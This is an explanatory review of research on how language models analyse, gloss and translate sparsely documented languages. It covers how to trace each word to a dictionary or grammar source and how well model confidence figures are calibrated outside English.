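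For these languages, Zhang and colleagues asked the open models every question for which Grambank has an answer, not only the easier 22. Always giving the most common answer among the world's languages would score 74.8%, and neither model beat that, however many sentences it was given.

The results were worse for unusual features, which were tested by 952 questions where the most common answer was wrong. Gemma 4 answered 41.0% of these correctly when given only the language's name and 36.7% when also given 16 sentence pairs. Qwen3.6's score fell from 46.6% to 35.5%. Adding more sentences did not raise either model clearly above its name-only score.

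When a model describes a language, defaulting to common features is a bad error because a linguist can guess those without help and usually wants to learn from the text where the language departs from them. If a database used such answers to fill its blanks, its overall accuracy might look respectable, but it might also make the languages look more alike than they are.

There are reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Some of the questions cannot be answered from any small set of sentences, so a perfect score was never possible. On the 22 easier questions, the open models scored about two points higher on 15 of these languages than always giving the most common answer would. A larger model may also do better. Letting the two models reason at greater length made their outputs on enciphered text 5 to 14 times longer but no more accurate.

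Zhang and colleagues advise linguists to treat a model's output on an unfamiliar language as a hypothesis to check, especially when it agrees with the pivot. That seems to me a good rule of thumb for anyone using such a system, and it takes little effort to follow when the text is short.

### Applying a rule from a grammar

If the record already states a rule, a model only has to apply it, not discover it. Taguchi and Sproat (2026) tested how well models apply rules in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*. They used constructed languages so that models had no real language to remember. They wrote 45 English sentences and nine sets of rules. Eight sets resembled real languages, such as Welsh and Turkish, and the ninth combined several rare features. A model had to turn each sentence into a line of glosses by rearranging it and adding the right grammatical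 labels.

Three of the six models made no word-order mistakes under the Welsh-like and Arabic-like rules, which put the verb first. Models made more mistakes with rarer word orders, such as those that begin with the object, though the correlation was weak. On a combined error score where zero is perfect, the six models averaged 28 for the Welsh-like rules and 85 for the set of rare features.

The models also kept English words that the rules made unnecessary. Under the hardest rules, "The children played in the park" needs a prefix on "park" to show location, which makes the English "in" redundant. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, got the word order and most of the prefixes right but left an "in" after "park". GPT-4o-mini ignored the prefixes and wrote "park the in played children the". These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but it is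 still worth checking for stray English prepositions.

The stronger models improved considerably when Taguchi and Sproat added a final step with a summary of the grammar and four glossed sentences. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error score fell from 54 to 15, but GPT-4o-mini's barely improved. Because they added the summary and the examples together, this test cannot show which of them caused the improvement.

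Earlier research on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, tried to separate the two. In 2024, Tanzer and colleagues gave models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate. The models could do this to a degree, but less well than a person who had studied the same materials. Aycock and colleagues then split the book's example sentences from its explanations and found that the examples accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

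A model given a grammar book may imitate its examples and make little use of its rules. Imitation works when the new sentence resembles one in the book, but it helps less with a gap, where there is no example to follow.

### Building new words from real parts

Models can also fill a gap in vocabulary by inventing a word that follows the language's rules. Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency*, collected 73 words that two older versions of ChatGPT invented while translating three texts into Irish. The texts were about wind energy, computer processors and synthetic life. The words included 63 nouns and 10 verbs, and six of the verbs were correctly formed.

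For "we sequenced", for example, GPT-4 wrote *shraitheamar*. It treated the Irish noun *sraith* ("series" or "sequence") as a verb, changed the first consonant as the past tense requires, and added the right ending for "we". For "tends to" it wrote *tendeann*, the English word "tend" with an Irish present-tense ending. Neither verb exists in Irish, but both forms follow the language's rules for conjugating verbs.

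Some of the other invented forms broke grammatical rules. In *athsraitheadh*, the model added a prefix meaning "again" but left out the consonant change that should follow it. A learner with a grammar book could catch that error, but would probably find nothing wrong with *shraitheamar*.

The experiment made invention more likely than it would be in ordinary use. Castilho and colleagues chose scientific texts because general news had produced no invented words in a pilot test. When a translation left a word in English, which is an honest way to show a gap, they told the model to translate that word too. The smaller model invented 2.14 words per 1,000 tokens and the larger one 0.86, but these rates are weak evidence of how often a current model would invent words if it could leave a word untranslated.

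People coin words similarly. An Irish dictionary from 1959 has *gairdín ainmhithe*, "garden of animals", for "zoo", while one from 1977 has the borrowed *zú*. A model's coinage might be a reasonable suggestion for speakers to accept or reject. *Shraitheamar* would have counted as inferred if the model had written that it made the verb from *sraith* and explained how, but it didn't, so the word was an unmarked guess.

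Readers of Irish can look up a suspicious word in a large dictionary. For a language like Velmari, with 900 recorded words, the dictionary lacks most real words, so a word's absence is only weak evidence that the model invented it.

### Translating out of a little-known language

A model's English translation can be fluent whether or not it matches the meaning of the original. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sentences about COVID-19 in 36 languages. The latest tests, run in May and June 2026, used Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and five language models.

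The translations were good for widely used languages and very bad for Dinka, from South Sudan, and Kanuri. Some translations were unrelated to the original. GPT-5.4 turned a Kanuri sentence about setting time limits on surveillance into one that began "The people have ten fingers and ten toes". Others were based on a single word that the model had recognised. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite translated a Kanuri sentence about face masks, which contained the word "Panama", into text about the Panama Papers and tax evasion.

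Partly correct translations are harder to catch. One Dinka sentence meant that several cities were offering drive-in tests as of 19 March. Gemini's translation kept the date and the testing but added that the people were "all remembered in prayer". Bansal and colleagues found religious themes in many of the invented passages. Bible translations make up much of the available text in some of these languages, which may explain the themes, though nobody has tested this here.

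The most dangerous errors are probably the plausible ones, because nothing in the English would make a reader suspicious. For example, a Kanuri sentence said that Turkey had seized ventilators on their way to Spain, but Gemini translated it as Turkey sending ventilators to Spain.

Four people compared 42 of Gemini's translations from Dinka with the correct English. Depending on the evaluator, 38% to 60% had critical errors and 19% to 33% were usable. Someone who doesn't read Dinka has no reliable way to tell which translations are usable.

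Claude Haiku 4.5 often declined instead, refusing 62% of the Dinka sentences and 35% of the Kanuri ones. In one case it explained that it could not translate the line "without risking significant errors". Bansal and colleagues counted a language as supported if a model usually produced a translation, so GPT-5.4-mini supported all 36 languages and Claude did not. Their separate quality scores do penalise invented text, but a buyer who looked only at the list of supported languages would have preferred GPT-5.4-mini, the model that guessed.

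All five language models were either fairly small or had extended reasoning turned off. Larger models or extended reasoning might produce better results on Dinka, though Bansal and colleagues found that turning reasoning on for GPT-5.4-mini made it slow and often left the output blank.

### Translating into a little-known language

Translating into the sparsely documented language is usually harder, because the model has to produce every form itself. When translating a Velmari sentence about weaving into English, a model may guess "baskets" for *kelamti* from the surrounding words. To produce *kelamti*, it needs both the noun and the plural suffix, and with only one of them it can write the wrong word.

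The scores in Bansal and colleagues' study fit this. GPT-5.4 scored 61 when translating Amharic, the main language of Ethiopia, into English and 31 when translating English into Amharic, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. Some of the difference arises because the scale does not treat all languages alike, but the models scored higher when translating into English for almost every language with few resources.

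The errors also look different. Gemini left 79% of the sentences blank when translating into Kanuri and 55% when translating into Dinka. GPT-4o and Claude sometimes repeated the same two or three syllables to the end of the line when writing Nigerian Fulfulde. When asked for Kurmanji Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote Sorani Kurdish, which uses a different script. These failures are easy to see, even for someone who knows none of the languages.

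An English reader may wonder why a translation about hand dryers mentions "the village of the hand", as one of Gemini's Dinka translations did. The same reader has no sense of what is odd in Dinka, so an invented word with the right endings, or a sentence of real words in English order, is much harder to notice. A translation into a sparsely documented language therefore needs marking more than a translation out of it, even when the two contain the same number of guesses.

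### Signs of each kind of filling

These signs can justify a closer look, but a guess may show none of them.

| Source of the guess | Signs to look for |
|---|---|
| Memory of the language | The model names the language or states facts that are not in the supplied text; its answer stays the same when the translations are removed |
| Grammar of the pivot language | Words follow the English order one by one; an English "in" or "the" is left over; the analysis changes when the translations are in another language |
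| Commonest pattern | The model gives the same analysis for several unrelated languages and misses their unusual features |
| New word from real parts | Correct endings appear on a root that the dictionary lists only as a noun, or on an English root |
| Invented English translation | The English shares only a name, date or number with the original; it contains prayers or other religious matter that doesn't fit the topic |
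| Breakdown when writing the language | Syllables repeat; the output is blank; the text is in a related language or the wrong script |

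## Tracing each word and gloss to its source

Signs of guessing can help a reader decide which words to check, but only a search of the record can settle whether a word is in it. That search should come before any question about the model's confidence. A model might give 90% for both *sona*, which has an entry in the Velmari dictionary, and *orsel*, which has none. A reader who saw only those figures would not know that *orsel* lacks any evidence. Sorting the words by their evidence first also makes the question about confidence more precise. For *kelamti*, the question is whether "basket" takes the regular plural, while for *orsel* it is whether the word is real.

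### The procedure

1. Split each word into its parts.
2. Look up each part in the record, checking its form and its meaning together.
3. Write down the entry or sentence that supports the part, with its source, page and dialect.
4. State the rule that joins the parts, and give a source for the rule.
5. Label the word attested, inferred or invented. To count as attested, the whole word must appear in a source with this meaning.

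A person or a separate search program should look up each word and gloss, because Zhang and colleagues found that models may quote sentences that do not support their answers.

Splitting a word can be hard when sounds merge where its parts meet. *CWoMP* (Alper, Rice and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Tsez, a language of the north-east Caucasus. The word *ragäλin*, from a sentence meaning "Who licked the butter out of it?", consists of the prefix *r-*, the verb *agi* ("lick"), the question marker *-a* and the quotation marker *-λin*. A search for *agi* in the written word finds nothing because the *i* and the *a* have merged into *ä*. The fourth step therefore also has to cover sound changes, or a correct analysis will look invented.

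Here is the trace for the Velmari sentence *Sona tiru kelamti ba orsel*, "Grandmother weaves baskets from willow". The language and the page numbers are invented.

| Word | Parts | Support in the record | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *sona* | *sona*, "grandmother" | Dictionary, p. 41; story 2, line 6 | Attested |
| *tiru* | *tiru*, "weave" | Dictionary, p. 47; sketch, p. 14: verbs never change form | Attested |
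| *kelamti* | *kelam*, "basket", and *-ti*, plural | Dictionary, p. 22; sketch, p. 9: *-ti* on eleven other nouns | Inferred |
| *ba* | *ba*, "from" | Dictionary, p. 3: "from (a place)" | Form attested, this use invented |
| *orsel* | None found | Nothing in the dictionary, sketch or stories | Invented |

The dictionary lists *ba* as "from", so it would pass a quick check. Writing out the full entry shows that it covers only places, while the sentence needs "made from". English uses one word for both, so the model may have copied the English pattern. A line about a bowl made from clay in one of the stories could show whether *ba* also has this meaning.

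Anyone can search a 30-page grammar sketch for the plural rule. For longer grammars, *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists* (2026) describes a program that uses a language model to search reference grammars in separate steps and keeps the evidence from each step. The program did well when checked against expert-compiled databases.

### Finding candidates in a dictionary

Software can do much of the second step. Before a model translates a sentence, a *retrieval* program searches the dictionary for entries that resemble its words and adds them to the prompt. *WARDEN* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Wardaman, a language of Australia's Northern Territory with two remaining full speakers. The project had six hours of annotated recordings and a dictionary of about 2,000 entries, which covers about 30% of the vocabulary in the recordings.

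WARDEN first transcribes speech, making about one error for every two words, so its dictionary search has to tolerate small differences. For each word, the program counts the letters it must add, remove or change to reach a dictionary entry, and divides by the length. It keeps up to three entries with a result below 0.2. In one recording, WARDEN transcribed *danani* as *nanani*. One wrong letter in six gives a result of about 0.17, so the search could still find an entry for the right word.

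The same tolerance also produces false matches. In English, it would match "carrot" with "parrot". WARDEN also suggests a recorded prefix or suffix whenever a word begins or ends with the same letters, so in English it would find the *un-* of "unhappy" in "uncle". In both cases, the trace leads to a real entry that is unrelated to the word.

The published tests give some idea of how much false matches harm translation. On a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, the system scored 6.1 without dictionary entries and 12.4 with them. When Zhang, Hou and colleagues raised the mismatch limit from 0.2 to 0.5, the score fell to 8.2, presumably because more of the entries were irrelevant. Lowering the limit to 0.1 also reduced the score, to 10.7, so some of the near matches were useful. These scores are for whole translations, and the team did not count the false matches. WARDEN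 gives the model the mismatch figure beside each entry, and a tool could easily show readers the same figure.

Exact matches can mislead too. Elsner and Liu (2025), in *Prompt and circumstance*, looked up Tsez words one at a time in a collection of glossed sentences. The word *mec* means both "tongue" and "language", and simple lookup returned "language" in a sentence that means "she poked her tongue out". GPT-4o, which also had the English translation, chose "tongue". But it mislabelled the sentence's verb, whose ending marks either a past event that the speaker did not witness or a verb linked to another clause. Both labels have plenty of sources, so a useful trace lists a form's other recorded meanings and gives the reason for choosing one.

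The lookup program in that study printed a question mark for any word it had never seen. Despite this crude method, it labelled more whole words correctly than GPT-4o in two of the seven languages, with 72% against 66% in a small Arapaho sample and 69% against 65% in Uspanteko, a Mayan language of Guatemala. It did far worse than GPT-4o on Lezgi, a relative of Tsez, with 26% against 76%.

CWoMP, built by Alper and colleagues, is stricter. It divides and glosses a word by choosing each part from a list of recorded parts, so it cannot output any others. When the right part is missing, it picks the nearest one. For Gitksan, which had only 31 training sentences, the list lacked an average of 45% of the parts in each test sentence. The output looks fully traceable, but many parts must trace to the wrong entry, so I would prefer a question mark wherever the right part is missing.

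### When the dictionary contradicts the model

A model given a dictionary entry may still use a different meaning that it learned in training. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, measured how often this happens. They gave each of 150 familiar Mandarin nouns a false English meaning and asked nine models to translate sentences containing them. One prompt stated that *mǎnóng*, "programmer", means "apple". Some sentences suited the usual meaning, such as one about employment, while others suited the new one, such as one about ripeness. The prompts introduced the new meaning in five ways.

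| How the prompt introduced the new meaning | Answers that used it |
|---|---|
| With an instruction to ignore new rules | 60% |
| As a rule in a language game | 72% |
| As a word in a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 78% |
| As a bare dictionary entry | 82% |
| With an instruction to use it even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84% |

Overall, 75% of the answers used only the new meaning and 19% used only the usual one. The share using only the new meaning was 86% when the sentence suited that meaning and 64% when it suited the usual one. It ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 98% for Gemma-3-27B. In a second experiment, where both meanings fitted the sentence, it was 80% overall.

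A tool that listed every supplied entry as a source would therefore make many false citations. Even with a bare dictionary entry, 18% of the answers did not follow it. The tool has to check whether the translation contains the entry's meaning.

The opposite failure, using the new meaning when the prompt says to ignore it, matters more to anyone with an unreliable dictionary. Seven of the nine models did this more often than not. Turning on extended reasoning cut GPT-5.5's rate from 29% to zero, but it led the two Qwen3 models to use the new meaning almost every time. Wu and colleagues advise leaving out entries known to be unsuitable, which is safer than adding a warning that the model may not follow.

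Weaker wording helps with entries that are merely doubtful. Changing "means" to "may mean" cut the overall figure from 75% to 57%. The drop was much larger where the sentence suited the usual meaning (64% to 39%) than where it suited the new one (86% to 75%). A retrieval program could use "means" for exact matches and "may mean" for near ones.

These were everyday nouns in a language the models know well. A model has probably learned very little Wardaman that could conflict with a dictionary entry, so it may follow entries more readily, including false matches. The Mandarin results suggest the same. Models used the new meaning 71% of the time for the most common words and 79% for the rarest.

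### Testing whether a citation is enough

A cited passage can be relevant without containing enough to produce the answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, count a passage as *verifiable provenance* only if the same model, given the same question and that passage alone, produces an equivalent answer. They call the passage *minimal* if removing any one sentence changes the answer.

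The idea came partly from work with journalists, who have to find the names of officers in long police files. The researchers' program, BLIP, discards blocks of text that look irrelevant and then removes sentences from the rest, repeating the question as it goes. It stops when it cannot remove another sentence without changing the answer. Asking a model to name its evidence was much less reliable. The passages named by three older models reproduced the answer in only 53% to 74% of cases.

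In Velmari, suppose a model cites only the dictionary entry for *kelam* as its source for *kelamti*. If it then sees that entry alone and has to translate "baskets", it has no evidence for *-ti*, so the citation should fail. Adding the page on plurals would fix it. The test should also reject a citation to an unrelated entry. But it would miss several problems that are common in dictionaries and grammars:

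- The source may be wrong. Lawson's mistaken entry for the Tuscarora word for beaver would pass every time.
- A rule may have exceptions on another page. If the model overlooked them, it gives the same answer with or without that page, so the minimal passage leaves them out and the reader never sees them.
- Some answers depend on the whole record. No short passage can show that the record has no word for willow.
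- A passage may contain the right answer by coincidence. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about a paper's publication year, where a reference to a different paper happens to contain the same year.
- The model may already know the answer. It could then reproduce it from any passage, or from none, so a tester should also ask the question with no passage at all.

Lin and colleagues use the term *true provenance* only for a passage that would lead a person to the same answer. If the passage is a dictionary entry or a rule on one page of a grammar, and the tool shows it, a reader can usually check this in a minute or two.

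### What linguists ask for

Rice, von der Wense and Palmer (2025), in *Interdisciplinary Research in Conversation*, asked three linguists to try GlossLM, a model trained on glossed sentences from 1,800 languages. One worked on Teotitlán del Valle Zapotec (Mexico), one on Kotiria (north-west Amazon), and one on Arapaho. Each had at least ten years' experience glossing the language. They each supplied 25 sentences with English translations, corrected the model's glosses, and then completed a survey and an interview.

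All three linguists said that glossing from scratch would be easier and faster than correcting GlossLM's output. In Kotiria, the model did badly, adding person prefixes to a language that has none. The Arapaho linguist would not use it even though its Arapaho glosses scored 79 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones. The main reason was that GlossLM printed the glosses without showing how it had divided the words. A linguist who sees *heneenei3oobei3i'* above "IC.tell.the.truth-3PL" has to work out which letters mean "they" before checking whether the gloss is right.

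The Kotiria linguist complained that the model "just invents lots of glosses", and she or he could not tell what one label, NARR, meant. Rice and colleagues searched the training data and found 314 uses of NARR in sentences from unidentified languages and none in sentences labelled as Kotiria. The model probably took the label from another language, but only someone with access to the training data could have discovered that.

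Evidence from three people and one tool is limited, and an earlier experiment by Baldridge and Palmer found that a linguist worked faster when correcting a machine's suggestions. The results may differ because of how easily the linguist can check the suggestions. In response to the complaint about word division, Ginn, Tjuatja and colleagues (2026) have since trained a model that divides words as it glosses them, described in *Massively Multilingual Joint Segmentation and Glossing*.

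Bjerva's 2024 survey of 34 linguists, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found a similar demand for evidence. The linguists wanted predictions drawn from texts and tied to particular examples. They did not think it useful for a program to predict one grammatical feature of a language from its other features. For example, a program might predict that a language with verbs at the end of the sentence also has postpositions. That is often true, but a linguist can make the same guess unaided.

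Shandilya, Buchholz and Palmer (2026) come close to this in *GlossAssist* with an interface for CWoMP that shows the relevant dictionary entries and grammar rules beside the proposed word divisions and glosses. The linguist accepts, changes or rejects each proposal. The researchers have not yet tested whether the interface saves linguists time.

### Where tracing goes wrong

Unless the user turns the feature off, GlossAssist adds every accepted gloss to its dictionary and retrieves it for later sentences. This could undermine a trace, because the program can later display an accepted guess as evidence. Shandilya and colleagues acknowledge that people may accept plausible suggestions too easily when they are tired or short of time. Each entry should record where it came from, and a model's suggestion should not count as attested until a speaker or an independent source has confirmed it.

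Spelling differences can also make a real word look invented. CWoMP learned the Uspanteko word for "grandmother" as *tiit'*, so it missed the same word when a test sentence spelled it *tit'*. A looser search would catch this pair, but it would also match more unrelated words with similar spellings. Showing the source's exact spelling at least lets the reader judge whether two forms are the same word.

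Dialects are harder to handle, because a correct citation can support a word from the wrong dialect, as could have happened with the Yup'ik disaster leaflets. Labelling a word "attested" is useful to a teacher only if the label also gives a place, and preferably a speaker and a date. A word from an old source also needs support from a second, independent source, which excludes later dictionaries that copied the entry.

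The hardest cases are words that a model has learned from a source it cannot identify. *Orsel* might be the real Velmari word for willow, picked up in training from a missionary's letter that nobody working on the language has seen. As Lin and colleagues point out, methods for tracing an answer to training data need access to that data, which developers often withhold. Asking the model where it found the word does not help, since it may invent a source. *Orsel* therefore has to keep the label "invented", even if it is right, until someone finds the letter or asks a speaker.

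## Estimating how likely a guess is to be right

Tracing leaves some words labelled "inferred" or "invented", and a reader still needs to know which of them are worth using. The eleven recorded plurals give some basis for judging *kelamti*, "baskets", but any estimate for *orsel*, "willow", has to come from the model itself. Researchers have four main ways of getting such an estimate, and they have compared them across many languages, though nearly always languages with plenty of text.

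### Where a confidence figure comes from

The easiest confidence figure to obtain is the probability that the model gave to each token it chose. This figure can be misleadingly low when several words would fit in the same place. For example, "big" and "large" may each get less than 50%, although either would be right.

In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026), a model translated the mock-archaic sentence "Plougheth mine feeldes" into Russian but wrote that the fields were being irrigated. The Russian for "my" was correct but had a probability of only 9%. The first of the wrong verb's four tokens had a probability of 17%, but the other three had about 90% each, presumably because the rest of a word is easy to predict once it has begun. A program that marked only low-probability tokens would have flagged a correct word and most likely missed the last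 three tokens of the wrong one.

Even without access to a chatbot's probabilities, anyone can ask it how sure it is. The answer may be a number, a letter grade or a hedging word such as "probably". However, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong more often in other languages than in English. Stated numbers can also be uninformative. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, cites a finding by Feng and colleagues that a model may state almost the same confidence every time in languages with few resources.

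A third way is to ask the same question repeatedly and compare the answers. If a model gives five different Velmari words for "willow" in five attempts, it is probably inventing them. *Semantic entropy* refines this by grouping answers with the same meaning, so that "big" and "large" count as agreement. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) checks translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, by comparing the output of different models and by translating the English back into Pali. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models tend to make the same mistakes. For example, they could all copy English in using *ba* for "made from".

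The last way is to train a small classifier, often called a *probe*, on the model's *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it produces an answer. The probe learns from answers already marked right or wrong, then estimates whether a new answer is right. This requires access to the activations, which most commercial chatbots don't provide.

### Scoring the figures

Suppose a model supplies ten Velmari words, four with 95% confidence and six with 85%, and a speaker then checks them.

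| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 1 |
| 85% | 1 | 5 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

N is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. Accuracy is 75% in the 95% bin, a gap of 0.20, and 17% in the 85% bin, a gap of 0.68. The ECE is therefore 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.49. Perfect calibration would give an ECE of zero.

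The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

The ten words give 0.45. Again, lower is better.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

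AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (right answers × wrong answers)

There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs to compare. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15, the wrong answer has it in one, and the two tie in 8. Counting each tie as half gives 19/24, or 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This model ranks its answers fairly well but is badly overconfident: its average confidence is 89%, but only 40% of its answers are right. A teacher who used only the 95% words would do much better than one who used them all, but a teacher who trusted the 85% figure would put five wrong words into a lesson. The table compares this model with one that gives every word 40%, and with a version of this model that gives 75% instead of 95% and 17% instead of 85%.

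| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Same confidence, 40%, for every word | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| First model, corrected | 0 | 0.16 | 0.79 |

The model that always gives 40% is perfectly calibrated, but its figures cannot help anyone choose between *kelamti* and *orsel*. Correcting the first model's figures improves its calibration without changing their ranking. The correction must come from a separate set of checked words, because one fitted exactly to ten words may not work for others.

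### Calibration outside English

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison, covering eight families of mid-sized open models on multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages. It uses the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. The table shows averages for two of the models on exam questions in 15 languages.

| | LLaMA3 accuracy | LLaMA3 ECE | LLaMA3 AUROC | Aya accuracy | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
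|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | 0.05 | 0.80 | 57% | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| High-resource languages | 47% | 0.22 | 0.67 | 52% | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Low-resource languages | 36% | 0.23 | 0.61 | 38% | 0.30 | 0.65 |

LLaMA3's calibration is far better in English than in other languages, but hardly differs between the high-resource and low-resource groups. The ranking gets steadily worse from English to the high-resource group to the low-resource group. In Yoruba, LLaMA3 has an ECE of only 0.08, one of its best results, but it answers just 27% of the questions correctly, when guessing would get 25%. The ECE is low because the model's confidence was low too. A developer who looked only at the ECE might conclude that the model was ready for Yoruba.

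The link with resources is clearer on Belebele, a reading test in 122 language varieties. LLaMA3's Brier score and AUROC tend to be better for languages with more web pages, with correlations of −0.59 and 0.66 respectively.

The errors also go in different directions. Outside English, LLaMA3 was underconfident, while Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. A tool therefore cannot subtract the same amount from every model's confidence.

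Zhou and colleagues' correction uses the model's *layers*, the successive stages (32 in LLaMA3) through which it processes text. Normally only the last layer's output is converted into a probability. The researchers applied the same conversion to every earlier layer and recorded how much probability each assigned to the model's final answer. In English, calibration improved up to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best a few layers earlier and then got worse, perhaps because training on mostly English text has shaped the last layers.

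The LACE method uses questions with known answers in each language to find layers that are better calibrated than the model's final layer. It averages the probabilities from those layers and can then rescale the result. On new exam questions, this cut LLaMA3's average ECE from 0.22 to 0.06, and to 0.03 with the best rescaling. LLaMA3's AUROC also rose from 0.64 to 0.73 before rescaling. Aya's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.11 while its AUROC stayed at 0.68, so its probabilities matched its accuracy more closely but were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

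The gains were smaller when LLaMA3 had to write short answers to factual questions: LACE reduced the ECE outside English from 0.26 to 0.21 and made it slightly worse in English. Translating into a little-known language is closer to writing an answer than to choosing one of four options, so LACE would probably help less with Velmari than it did on the exams. Someone would also have to write the Velmari questions and answers first.

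### Detectors that hold up better than the models

*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers gave four open models factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, such as "What is the capital of Irion County?" One model correctly answered "Mertzon" in English and German, but answered "Albemarle" in Hindi and "Harbor Beach" in Bengali. The researchers tested whether different detectors could tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

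On the questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy was 64% lower in Bengali than in English, and 66% lower in Urdu. The AUROC of a classifier that uses the models' activations was only 6% lower in Bengali and 11% lower in Urdu. The classifier also did better than two methods that compare repeated answers.

The percentages somewhat understate the classifier's decline, because an AUROC of 0.5 is already chance, while accuracy can fall to zero. The classifier's average AUROC in English was 0.79, so a drop of 11% removes about 30% of its advantage over chance. That is still less than half of the relative drop in the models' accuracy.

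The classifiers had also trained on about 2,000 marked answers in each language. When the researchers trained a similar classifier only on English answers, its AUROC fell to about 0.56 in Bengali and 0.52 in Urdu, barely better than chance. Adding training answers in each language brought the AUROC back to roughly its earlier level.

Transfer can work better between languages that have more in common. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on French answers. With Qwen3 8B, its AUROC was 0.82 in French and Spanish, 0.73 in Polish and 0.70 in English. If a sparsely documented language has a well-documented relative, training a probe on the relative might be worthwhile. But all six languages in that study are major ones that the models had seen in quantity, and neither study included a language that the model hardly knew.

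### Do the two sets of findings conflict?

Zhou and colleagues found that confidence is much less reliable outside English, while Datta and colleagues found that error detection still works fairly well there. The findings differ mostly because Zhou and colleagues' main result is about calibration, while Datta and colleagues measured only ranking. Calibration can get much worse while ranking stays the same, as in the example of the ten Velmari words.

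That doesn't explain everything, because ranking also fell when Zhou and colleagues measured it. The other difference is that Zhou and colleagues started with the model's own final probabilities, while Datta and colleagues trained a classifier for each language. On exam questions in Bengali, LLaMA3's own probabilities had an AUROC of 0.58. A classifier for a similar Llama model scored roughly 0.63 to 0.66 on the same kind of questions, still well below its English score of 0.78. The small drops that Datta and colleagues emphasise come mainly from the questions about capitals, countries and official languages.

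The studies agree that a model's internal states often indicate errors better than its final probabilities do. But using them this way requires answers that someone has checked, and 2,000 checked answers may be more than anyone can provide for a language with 900 recorded words and a handful of elderly speakers.

### When the ranking itself is poor

Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. Grimbly tested seven models on exam questions in 16 African languages and found an average AUROC of 0.60 for token probabilities, against 0.82 in English. Estimating confidence by asking the same question several times gave similar results.

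Grimbly let each model skip the questions it was least sure of until its error rate was no higher than in English. On average, the models could then answer only 7.6% of the questions, compared with 51% if the same answers had been ranked perfectly. Rescaling the confidence figures cut the ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left the share of usable answers unchanged, because it did not change how the answers were ranked.

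The ranking may be poor because the questions were harder for the models in these languages. Confidence ranks answers just as poorly in English when the questions are very hard, with an AUROC of 0.54 on the hardest tenth. When Grimbly compared questions that were equally difficult in English, most of the gap remained. But the models still made more mistakes in the African languages, so the test could not separate the effect of weak confidence scores from that of harder questions. Whatever the cause, a tool that hides its least confident answers would also hide most of its good ones.

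Bigger models did not close the gap. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages. Translating the questions into English first closed about a quarter of the gap at equal English difficulty, but this requires a translation system that already works for the language.

### Asking about a translation word by word

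Whole-answer confidence is of limited use for a translation, where one word may be attested and the next invented. Marashian and colleagues asked two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, to judge their own translations from English into five languages. The prompts attributed the translations to "an LLM", so that the models would not favour their own work. The researchers tried five kinds of prompt:

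- for the whole translation, list every part you are unsure of;
- for each word, give a number from 0 to 1;
- for each word, give a letter from a ("very certain") to f ("very uncertain");
- for each token, give a number;
- for each token, give a letter.

The table shows how well three of the prompts, used with Llama3-70B, found errors that human annotators had already marked. The scores are F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a method catches most of the errors without raising many false alarms.

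| Translation into | Whole-output list | Word, number | Word, letter | Token probability | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Hindi | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Russian | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Chinese | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

All of these scores are poor. Errors were rare, which makes them hard to find, but a translator who relied on any of these methods would miss many errors or check many correct words. With Aya23, the word-by-word letters were the worst method apart from random guessing, so the best prompt for one model may be a bad choice for another.

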